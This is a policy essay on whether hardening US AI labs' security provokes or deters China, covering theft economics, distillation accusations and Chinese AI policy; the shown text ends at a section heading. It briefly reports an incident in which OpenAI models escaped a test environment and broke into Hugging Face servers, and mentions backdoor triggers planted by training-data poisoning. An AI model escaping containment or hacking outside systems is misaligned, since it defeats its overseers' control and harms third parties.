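In the most recent of these works, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that the United States could lose a race to superintelligence, provoke a war, or help create AI that nobody controls. They think a race would bring an intense security dilemma. They argue that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if talk of an AI race takes hold.

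That warning is about racing, and it doesn't automatically apply to lab security. Rendall and colleagues treat secrecy mainly as a result of racing, whereas the provocation argument holds only if secrecy also causes racing. Katzke and Futerman discuss security as part of a crash programme to build superintelligence, and a rival might fear the programme but pay little attention to its security. None of the three works offers evidence of a state speeding up its AI effort because another state's labs became harder to steal from.

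### Testing the links

Even if each link had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold only about 17% of the time. The argument about incentives needs only the first two links, so it is easier to defend.

Better security may not make the leader's advantage last. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls security that could keep out a superpower implausible, and proposes defending against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders instead. Those defenses would do little to stop China from stealing AI research. Jordan also points out that if fear of theft discouraged investment, few people would fund AGI research at today's level of security, yet OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round. This is probably because companies expect to earn money from customers before thieves can catch up.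 If so, slightly better security would add less to the incentive to race than Jordan's two extremes suggest.

It is also unclear whether China treats copying as insurance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that no theft had occurred, because successful spies would keep it secret. There is more public evidence of copying by distillation, which securing the weights doesn't prevent. A visitor to Beijing, quoted in the 2024 discussion *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower*, described "quiet confidence" among scientists, investors and business people that China would not fall far behind, and mentioned plans for data centres and domestic chips as grounds for it. This is one person's impression from two years ago, but people with that confidence would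 not be badly shaken by losing a chance to steal.

Secrecy makes cautious planners assume the worst, but a state that sees exactly how close its rival is may also race harder. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, knowing too much about a rival's progress made disaster more likely. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a pause easier to sustain. Lab security is also only one source of uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of them are often wrong. Opening the labs to spies would leave much of that uncertainty in place.

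There is little evidence that a follower would respond to hardening by racing. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues saw neither an obvious Chinese race to superintelligence nor the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, although both countries had tightened their controls on AI models that year. This suggests that modest hardening doesn't set off a race. But no lab yet has security that actually works, so the evidence doesn't rule out a stronger reaction to that. A follower short of chips may also be unable to race much harder. Spying harder takes fewer resources, and each successful theft becomes more valuable as other ways of catching up are closed off.

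The leader's tendency to see hostility in the response has the most support. Acheson's confidence that only the guilty could object to American measures is one precedent. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If so, American officials may already see a hostile race where none exists, even before China reacts to new security measures at the labs. Some of their suspicion has a better basis, since US agencies have accused particular Chinese firms of copying American models.

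### Whether the rival has a right to complain

An obvious objection to the whole argument is that better security deprives a rival of nothing it had a right to. China has no claim to OpenAI's weights, so it can't legitimately complain when OpenAI protects them better.

Rivals have no right to a lab's secrets, which is a good reason to blame them for a race, but it doesn't settle whether a race would follow. No state has a right to another's war plans either, yet a state that loses its spy in the enemy's headquarters will still prepare for worse. The provocation argument is a prediction about what a frightened government will do, and the fear depends on what the government has lost, whether or not it was entitled to it.

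The objection also fits restrictions on who may use a model better than it fits some other kinds of hardening, because these restrictions take away something that foreign companies could otherwise have bought. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for securing software, excluded Chinese and Russian firms. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that, relative to those firms, the large American firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software. Anthropic may choose its customers, but the excluded firms fell behind in defending themselves, and not because they had stolen anything. The Chinese government could reasonably count that as a loss of security. The Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, responded to American complaints about distillation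 by warning that barriers raised in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide.

The objection is strongest against anyone who would leave labs unsecured to avoid provoking China, but few people who make the provocation argument propose that. Katzke and Futerman, for example, want governments to agree not to build superintelligence, which would leave labs free to secure everything else.

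## The case that weak security invites theft

A state that leaves its labs poorly protected to avoid alarming a rival risks inviting theft. In the deterrence model, a greedy state looks for things it can take with little effort or risk, and a lab that can't keep out a determined intelligence service is an obvious target. If nobody punishes the first thefts, the thief learns that it can safely attempt more. Each theft also shrinks the leader's advantage, leaving it less time to make powerful AI safe before a rival catches up.

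### The warnings

In an early warning, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could help people develop cyberweapons and bioweapons for which there is no reliable defence (Matheny, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He said they would most likely use a model they had stolen from the United States or built with American technology. He thought the strongest argument for pausing AI development was that the labs needed time to fix their cybersecurity. He also asked the Defense Department to write security requirements into its contracts with AI developers (full transcript in Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

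In the same testimony, Matheny also proposed federal research into ways of breaking other countries' models, for example by corrupting their training data. A rival would have little reason to see hostility in the security requirements alone, but it might well see hostility in a plan that combined them with sabotage.

Aschenbrenner was more alarmed in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner wrote that the labs compared their security with that of ordinary start-ups, and predicted that they would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. The chapter estimated that stealing the labs' algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as having at least ten times the computing power. American export controls on chips perhaps tripled Chinese labs' computing costs, so stolen secrets could more than cancel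 the controls' effect.

The two years have passed without public proof of such a leak, although a successful one might well stay secret. Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a lead has held up better. He argued that a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one or two months would mean a breakneck race with no margin. The model by Roussel and colleagues supports this, because its competitors are most tempted to cut corners when they are neck and neck. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose, and better security doesn't oblige the leader to do so.

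Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. A country far behind could use it to accelerate its own research and catch up. Labs would probably use such a model internally before selling it, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* likewise considers the theft of unreleased models more dangerous than the theft of public ones.

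In April 2025 Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, published *America's Superintelligence Project*, which judged lab security far from adequate against a hostile state that made the labs a priority. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Gladstone concluded that neither the labs nor their data centres could stop such a state from stealing model weights. Arnold also highlights Gladstone's findings that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, and that hackers can work out a small model's design from the power use of the hardware running it.

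Arnold's own call for military-grade security, published in *War on the Rocks* that August, relied partly on Gladstone's findings. Arnold compares labs working towards advanced AGI to private nuclear facilities. Under the proposal, low-risk models would stay unregulated, but the state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets, such as weights and new algorithms, even at labs whose models pose only an intermediate risk. Arnold rejects the view that companies already have enough reason to protect themselves.

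If only one company pays for strong security, it falls behind its competitors. Aschenbrenner adds that the country would still gain if every lab accepted a 10% slowdown. Lyons, a former intelligence officer quoted in Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*, argues that if a foreign military were operating on American soil, "we would not ask our companies to fund their own defense". In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2026) wants Congress to demand assurances that companies can protect their technology before helping them with energy, finance or regulation.

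### When theft pays

These warnings establish that a state could steal from the labs. Whether it would want to depends on what it expects to gain. On average, an attempt pays when:

p × V > C

Here p is the chance of success, V is what the weights are worth to the thief, and C is the cost of the attempt. V can be large. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, of RAND, cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Nevo thought that anyone who got hold of a leading model's weights would save at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

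Suppose the weights are worth $300 million and an attempt to steal them costs $5 million. Theft pays if it succeeds more than once in 60 tries. If better security raises the cost of an attempt to $100 million, the thief needs to succeed more than once in three tries. The table shows the average result of a single attempt.

| Cost of attempt | Chance of success | Value to the thief | Average gain or loss |
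|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10% | $300 million | $25 million gain |
| $5 million | 1 in 60 | $300 million | Breaks even |
| $100 million | 10% | $300 million | $70 million loss |
| $100 million | 10% | $3 billion | $200 million gain |

A determined state would try more than once. Nevo and colleagues point out that many operations together have a better chance of success, even if each one is unlikely to work. With a 10% chance each time, a thief needs ten attempts on average. At $100 million each, those attempts would cost $1 billion, far more than the weights are worth. But if the thief could reuse tools and contacts from the first attempt, and each later one cost only $20 million, the average total would be $280 million and theft would pay again. A lab therefore needs to detect failed attempts and remove anything the attacker left behind, so that the next attempt has to start from nothing.

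The value of the weights to China is harder to estimate. Lohn describes China's incentives to steal as mixed, because American companies are racing to build the most capable AI while Chinese companies mostly try to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough. The Chinese government blocks American AI services, and it had apparently discouraged companies from buying American chips even after Washington loosened its export controls. The government may also distrust a stolen model, because its developer could have deliberately trained it to respond to a hidden trigger. Researchers have shown that adding as few as 250 documents to the training data can be enough to do this.

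But Lohn thinks the incentives for theft are growing, mainly because leading models have become useful for hacking. The companies also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws that an intelligence service would want. And because Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public, China would have to steal it to find out what it can do. Withholding a model can therefore make its weights more attractive to steal, so a lab needs to guard it better than a model it sells.

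Security that is good enough this year may not be good enough next year. Most defenders put several imperfect barriers in an attacker's way and expect the combination to hold. Lohn warns that this works less well against an AI attacker that never stops looking for gaps.

### What the record shows

Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that anyone running China's Ministry of State Security today would be looking at the frontier AI companies (Defense One, 2026). That is plausible, but the best public evidence concerns an engineer who took files from an employer and companies that copied models through services open to ordinary customers.

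Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, spent about a year in 2022 and 2023 copying confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train and run its AI models. Prosecutors said Ding wanted to use the technology to build AI systems in China and attract investors. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

The case supports the claim that weak security makes theft easy, since one employee could keep copying for so long at a company with a good reputation for security. It is weaker evidence of what a foreign intelligence service would do, because Ding was also trying to build a business. Punishment was slow too, with the jury reaching its verdict more than three years after the copying began.

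Evidence of copying by distillation covers far more companies. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the firms got round restrictions on Chinese users by going through cloud companies, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries, and spread their requests so that no single provider would see the whole pattern.

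The scale the agencies described is consistent with what companies had reported earlier. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that Anthropic had traced over 16 million interactions and over 24,000 accounts to three of the same firms.

The advisory is weaker where the agencies infer, from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation is the "critical core" of how these firms develop AI. The number of tokens a firm collects doesn't show how much of its model's ability came from them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a tenth of one percent of the total. Their contribution could still be large, because a small amount of good data can matter a lot in the last stages of training.

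The advisory's dates are also puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, and neither GPT-5 nor Sonnet 4.5 was available until after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Either way, the advisory is better evidence that the firms distilled American models than of how much distillation contributed to any particular model.

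In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. They found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Their finding doesn't independently confirm the agencies' accusation, because the committees drew on the September advisory. They also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, and that part of the problem isn't theft.

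The committees also cite evidence about the size of the American lead. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu may have caught up by copying, through its own research, or both. If it relied mostly on its own research, better security at American labs would have preserved little of the lead.

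China denies the accusations. After American officials threatened investigations and sanctions in July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The Associated Press (2026) reported that China objected again the day after the September advisory. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge in 2025, during *Nature*'s review of its paper on R1. It said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages in its training data might contain some output from those models.

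The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies call it a legitimate technique. They object to firms using it on models whose owners have forbidden it. The agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, not that it ordered them. A company that wants a good model cheaply has a commercial reason to distil one, whether its government is greedy, frightened or indifferent.

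### Denial and punishment

A state can discourage theft in two ways. Denial makes the theft fail or too difficult to be worthwhile, as locks do. Punishment makes the thief suffer afterwards, through sanctions, indictments or, in some proposals, company retaliation in cyberspace. The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in the late 1950s, in his work on deterring military attacks. Both methods appear in the recent American documents. For denial, the September advisory recommends that labs watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers so that the copies turn out worse. The House committees also recommend punishing those responsible for illicit extraction.

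Punishment adds a term to the thief's calculation. If q is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the thief, and F is the cost of the penalty, theft pays when:

p × V > C + q × F

If an attempt to rob a poorly secured lab costs $5 million and has a 50% chance of yielding model weights worth $300 million, the thief gains $145 million on average. With a 10% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $1.45 billion to make the attempt unprofitable. Better security that raised the cost to $100 million and cut the chance of success to 10% would turn the gain into an average loss of $70 million, even if nobody identified the thief.

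Large and reliable penalties are hard to arrange. Lohn thinks it is unclear whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit hostile distillation. Public accusations alone seem to achieve little. Anthropic had accused Moonshot by the time Toner testified in April 2026. According to the agencies, Moonshot still used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's newer Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out in July. Moonshot's access to Fable 5 was also a failure of denial, since Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China. Arnold criticises prosecutions like Ding's as "fundamentally reactive", because they catch spies only after the spies have got in.

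A lab can also use denial without knowing why the thief is stealing, and this advantage matters more for the security dilemma. A greedy state may want the weights to dominate others, a frightened state may want them as insurance against being dominated, and a company may want to save money. All of them need the theft to succeed without too much expense or risk, and none of them gets the weights if the lab's security holds. The case for strong security therefore doesn't depend on the deterrence model being right about China.

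The case for punishment does depend on whether the thief is greedy or afraid. Suppose the United States threatens penalties that would cost the thief an average of $100 million per attempt at the poorly secured lab. For a greedy state that isn't afraid, the gain from theft falls from $145 million to $45 million. A frightened state might take the threat as proof that the United States wants to hold it down, and conclude that it needs the weights more than ever. If the weights' value to that state doubled to $600 million, its gain from theft would rise to $195 million, so the threat would have made theft more attractive.

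Some Chinese analysts do see the American response this way. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum accusing China-based entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described it as part of a new round of technology controls against China. Yet by the centre's account, the memorandum called for companies and the government to share information and work together on their defences, which are measures of denial rather than punishment. Unlike punishment, such measures don't require accusing anyone, and the accusation may have caused more alarm than the measures did.

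Punishment works best on people American courts can reach. An engineer in California tempted to copy an employer's files for money has to consider years in prison, and Ding's conviction makes that risk more real. Prosecuting such a person also threatens the Chinese government much less than sanctioning its leading companies would, because every state prosecutes thieves on its own territory.

Fear still affects how strong security needs to be. A state that expects to be dominated if it falls behind might value the weights at $3 billion rather than $300 million. It would then find a $100 million theft attempt worthwhile unless the chance of success was below about 3%, so security that deters a state looking for a bargain may not be enough. If security does keep a frightened state out, its motive also matters, because a state that wanted the weights as insurance will look for safety in some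 other way, possibly by racing to develop AI.

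## The case that China's AI drive has its own causes

Both arguments so far rest on the assumption that American lab security strongly influences what China does, by frightening it or tempting it. On the independent-drive account, China's AI effort has domestic causes and would continue whatever American labs did. China's leaders want faster growth, higher productivity and machines to make up for an ageing workforce. They also want closer control of their own population, a more modern military, national prestige and technology that foreigners can't cut off.

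If this account is right, leaving American labs poorly protected would do little to restrain China's AI effort. Suppose that a fifth of that effort responds to American actions of every kind, and that better lab security would account for a tenth of that response. Forgoing better security would then reduce China's effort by 2%, and the labs would still be easy to steal from.

### From AlphaGo to Kimi K3

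In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. AlphaGo probably drew more attention to a policy that already existed. The Chinese government published its *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* two months after the match, but a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that officials wrote it to carry out a campaign that the State Council, China's cabinet, had begun in 2015. The purpose was to find new sources of economic growth.

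The State Council went much further in July 2017 with its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by then, up from a target of 150 billion yuan for 2020. Many of the reasons given in the plan were domestic. Growth was slowing, the population was ageing, and AI could improve hospitals, schools and courts. AI could also help the authorities notice changes in what groups of people were thinking and feeling, and the plan described its role in maintaining social stability as irreplaceable. Civilian and military researchers were also to share their results.

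But the plan puts foreign competition ahead of all this. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says that the major developed countries were already making AI a national strategy. The Obama White House, for example, had published a strategic plan for AI research in October 2016. So the State Council was reacting partly to other countries, but not to tight security at AI labs, since the leading American labs still published most of their research in 2017.

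Chinese companies had their own reasons to invest in AI, and the government was joining a boom that was already under way. In August 2017, DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* described medium-sized technology firms showing off self-driving cars, as well as Shanghai metro advertisements for English lessons taught by AI.

The American chip controls of October 2022 are the clearest case of the United States acting first. They restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. But the Chinese government already wanted self-reliance, since the 2017 plan had listed high-end chips among the things China lacked. The controls made that goal more urgent. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to build a chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers and to get more out of the computing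 power they have. Lohn suggests that the Party may also fear depending on technology that a foreign power could withdraw in a crisis.

DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025, and the model's quality and low cost surprised many American observers. Xi Jinping met the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, the following month. The government had long promoted AI, but Xi embraced DeepSeek after it had already succeeded. Chinese firms quickly added DeepSeek's models to products ranging from WeChat to air conditioners. That April, Xi listed China's strengths in AI as its data, complete industrial system, many possible applications and huge market, according to an official report quoted in AEI's *China's AI Strategy*. He wanted AI to upgrade traditional industries as well as create new ones.

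The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach a usage rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di describes the policy as a pragmatic search for tangible returns rather than a bet on AGI. The policy also carries domestic risks. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer thinks China may be the first country where AI causes widespread disruption to the labour market.

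The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 combines domestic and foreign motives. The Party's proposals for it, published in October 2025, called for fully implementing AI Plus and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other technologies that foreign governments can withhold. Xi had already set out the goal of becoming a technological powerhouse in a June 2024 speech, which the Party journal *Qiushi* put at the front of an issue in April 2025 (Bishop 2025, *Xi Jinping is investing in China's science and technology research*).

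China's models have kept improving. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking, according to Zhou Li's essay on AI and world order, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026). DeepSeek followed with V4 Pro in August. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding software flaws. All three companies published their models' weights.

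David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the remaining American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from between 12 and 14, and points out that it narrowed while American export controls were growing stricter. The controls didn't stop China, but China might have advanced more slowly without American models to learn from, since US agencies accuse both Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling them.

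### Whether Beijing is racing for general AI

Some scholars doubt that the Chinese government is racing American labs to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the AGI race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" and argues that Beijing puts long-term development first. Lohn told a congressional commission in April 2026 that it would be a mistake to assume the Chinese share the American fixation on the most advanced models.

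Some of the confusion comes from translation, which can make a routine industrial policy read like a plan for superhuman machines. The blog High Capacity examined official documents that use the Chinese term for AGI, including a set of measures by the city of Beijing, and found that they discuss the same computing power, data and applications as documents about ordinary AI.

China's entrepreneurs are more ambitious than its officials. Liang and other founders have spoken openly of pursuing AGI. Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025. According to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), this challenges the common belief that China cares only about practical uses. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Scientists may share the founders' ambition.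 According to CSET's *China’s Embodied AI*, an expert assessment of Chinese scientific literature supports the country's public claim to be working towards AGI.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, offers the most balanced assessment. It argues that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is for Silicon Valley, and might never be. Beijing could still change its mind, so the doubters' case from 2025 can't settle what China will do once AI automates much of AI research.

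If Beijing isn't racing for AGI, it has less reason to be alarmed when an American lab secures its AGI research. And if founders like Liang are racing because they want to build AGI, they already have a reason to do so, whether or not American labs tighten their security.

### What party sources say about losing control

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an unusually blunt warning about AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes more capable, it could develop goals that people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website ran an extract containing the warning, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests that the editors stood by it.

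According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The blogger adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The essay came out three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, so the journal's editors may have had foreign readers in mind.

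Qing Yuan recommends leaving companies room to experiment within firm safety limits, and does not propose slowing down. The essay also recommends starting international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief and public health. It blames the loss of trust between the major powers on countries it does not name that impose repeated export controls and form exclusive clubs, and it never mentions the security of American labs.

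Zhong Yan (2026) took a similar position in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an earlier article on the *Qiushi* website, from July 2026. It discussed an incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong accepted that loss of control was a real danger but insisted that stopping AI development was never the answer. Sheehan (2024) had already found, in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, that safety was moving up Beijing's agenda while remaining tied to competition with other countries.

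These articles fit fairly well with the view that China's AI drive has its own causes. They treat AI as too useful to give up and its dangers as a problem to manage. But a government that thinks AI could escape control also has a selfish reason to be cautious, and might agree to limits if it believed the United States would observe them too.

### The level of the effort and its direction

A spiral theorist can accept nearly all of this history and still object to the conclusion. Domestic causes may determine how much money, talent and computing power China devotes to AI, but American actions may still affect how fast it moves towards the most dangerous systems, how much it hides and how much it gives to the military.

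Suppose China spends $100 billion a year on AI, with 10% going to secret or military projects. If American measures led Beijing to raise that share to 20% without changing the total, the spending that most worries American planners would double from $10 billion to $20 billion. Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the measures had no effect.

The domestic and foreign causes are also hard to separate. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017. The swings follow both the state of the economy and how capable China's leaders think the country is relative to others. An American advance can therefore affect policy even if officials talk only about growth.

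National pride is another domestic motive that foreigners can inflame. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* connects Chinese enthusiasm for AI with memories of the "Century of Humiliation", when foreign powers defeated a China that had been slow to industrialise. When the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", he reminded many people of the Opium Wars.

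Not everyone in China wants a bigger AI effort. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, found academics, scientists and policy experts who worry about hype, wasted resources and lost jobs. By Glaser's reasoning about factions, a well-publicised plan to seal American labs could weaken these sceptics in budget debates.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race to China date from the 2017 plan, and a sponsored article by a defence contractor and a think tank soon compared the contest to the space race. The Chinese plan had cited foreign competition, and it gave Americans a reason to compete harder, much as the spiral model predicts.

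Events in 2026 provide a rough test of what provokes Beijing. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, several Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slowing down AI. Chinese officials made no public response. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with a similar proposal, but also called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese distillation to preserve the American lead. Within days, China's Foreign Ministry called the essay "fearmongering" and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) observes that the criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, not about slowing down. It found many Chinese experts sceptical of a slowdown, but some influential ones interested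 in it.

This is evidence that Beijing reacts to measures aimed at it. It is weaker evidence of a spiral, because officials reacted with words and nobody has shown that they changed a budget. The measures also concerned chips and distillation, and none of the major turning points since 2016 followed an American decision to secure a lab's weights. Anyone arguing for a spiral therefore has to reason by analogy from chip controls. That analogy is imperfect because chip controls block purchases that Chinese firms could previously make, while better security blocks theft.

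The release of open weights is also hard to explain as part of a security spiral. By September 2026 American labs had been tightening their security for some time, yet Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu were still giving their best models away. They had a commercial reason, since free models attract users, but a state hiding its AI effort out of fear would have been unlikely to let them. However, Beijing tightened its own controls on AI models and researchers during 2026, which gives the spiral theory some support.

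### Observations that would separate the accounts

The independent-drive account and the spiral model make different predictions about what happens after an American lab becomes much harder to rob.

| What to observe | If the drive is independent | If there is a spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese spending on advanced AI | Follows growth, budgets and chip supply | Rises beyond what these would explain |
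| Reasons in internal documents | Productivity, jobs, social stability | Lost access to American models, fear of the American lead |
| Secrecy | Companies publish weights while that wins customers | The state makes companies close their models even at a commercial loss |
| Military share | Follows the armed forces' existing plans | Grows soon after the change in security |
| Effect of visible American restraint | None | Secrecy or the military share falls |

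Internal documents would be the best evidence, but outsiders rarely see them, and public documents mostly give the reasons officials want people to hear. Timing is the next best evidence, provided the security measure comes alone. If Washington announced new chip controls in the same month, nobody could tell which had caused the reaction. A lab that improved its security quietly, without accusing anyone, would provide a clearer test than one that did so as part of a campaign against China.

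A mixed result is likely. China's spending on AI could depend on its domestic plans, while its secrecy depends on American behaviour. In that case, American restraint over lab security would not shrink China's effort but might keep it more open.

### The same question about American labs

American labs also have their own reasons to build powerful AI. According to Lohn, they hope for runaway advantages they could turn into profit, security or wellbeing. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its closest competitors were American. If China gave up AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers. Chinese officials who see every American advance as a bid for dominance may be making the same mistake as Americans who see every Chinese model as a move in a race to AGI.

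China nevertheless affects the direction of the American effort. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments because AI will soon be powerful enough to change the balance of power among nations. Amodei's September essay warned that the size of America's lead over China would limit how far America could slow down. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that China's progress affects how fast American labs move, even though their original motive was commercial.

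CNAS, an American think tank, advises Washington to rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. American officials now accuse China of taking American AI technology in the same ways.

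## The case for protection designed to reassure

The kind of security an AI lab has may matter as much as the amount. Measures that protect a lab well and are plainly useless for anything else might keep thieves out without giving a rival much reason for alarm.

This idea has a precedent in the last 15 years of the Cold War, when a group of mostly West German researchers tried to design armies that could stop an invasion but couldn't carry one out. They called this non-offensive defense, and it briefly influenced Soviet policy.

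### Armies that could not invade

Horst Afheldt, the West German researcher who did most to invent the idea, started from nuclear strategy. Nuclear deterrence is most stable when neither side would gain by striking first, and Afheldt wanted the same to be true of ordinary armies. An army should therefore pose no threat an enemy would want to eliminate early, and should offer no large targets. His 1976 scheme would have spread small units with advanced weapons evenly across the country.

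In *Nonprovocative Defence*, Spencer and Johansen (1985) asked the Danish sociologist Anders Boserup which forces a country with a nonprovocative defence would keep. He wanted infantry hidden all over the country, with missiles that had a range of about 100 kilometres and could home in on tanks and aircraft. Missiles from a wide area could then hit massed enemy tanks without the defender having to mass its own troops. The country would give up armoured forces that can advance under fire, so that its troops could not follow the missiles into enemy territory. It would also do without weapons like the cruise and Pershing missiles that NATO had recently installed in Europe. Those missiles frightened the Soviet Union and were easy to destroy on the ground, so in a crisis both sides would want to shoot first.

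Bjørn Møller, another Danish researcher, coined the term "non-offensive defense" and insisted that it did not mean sorting weapons into defensive and offensive ones. An invader needs air defences too. What matters is whether the armed forces as a whole could carry out an invasion. A country might therefore make an offensive army defensive by leaving out one essential part, such as the equipment for crossing rivers. For two states, A and B, Møller's test was:

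A's defence > B's offence, and B's defence > A's offence

The states don't have to be equally strong to pass, as these invented numbers show.

| Case | A's defence | A's offence | B's defence | B's offence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tank armies | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 | Balanced, but each could overrun the other |
| Equal defensive armies | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | Both safe |
| A stronger than B | 12 | 6 | 8 | 4 | Unequal, but both safe |

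Boserup also thought that stability had little to do with parity. *The Non-Offensive Defense of Europe*, a review of the debate from Science for Peace, says Boserup judged that NATO and Soviet bloc forces both failed the test because they were better suited to fast, deep attacks. In principle this is encouraging for AI, because the United States could keep its lead and China could still be safe, as long as China's defences could cope with anything American AI could do.

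### Gorbachev's cuts

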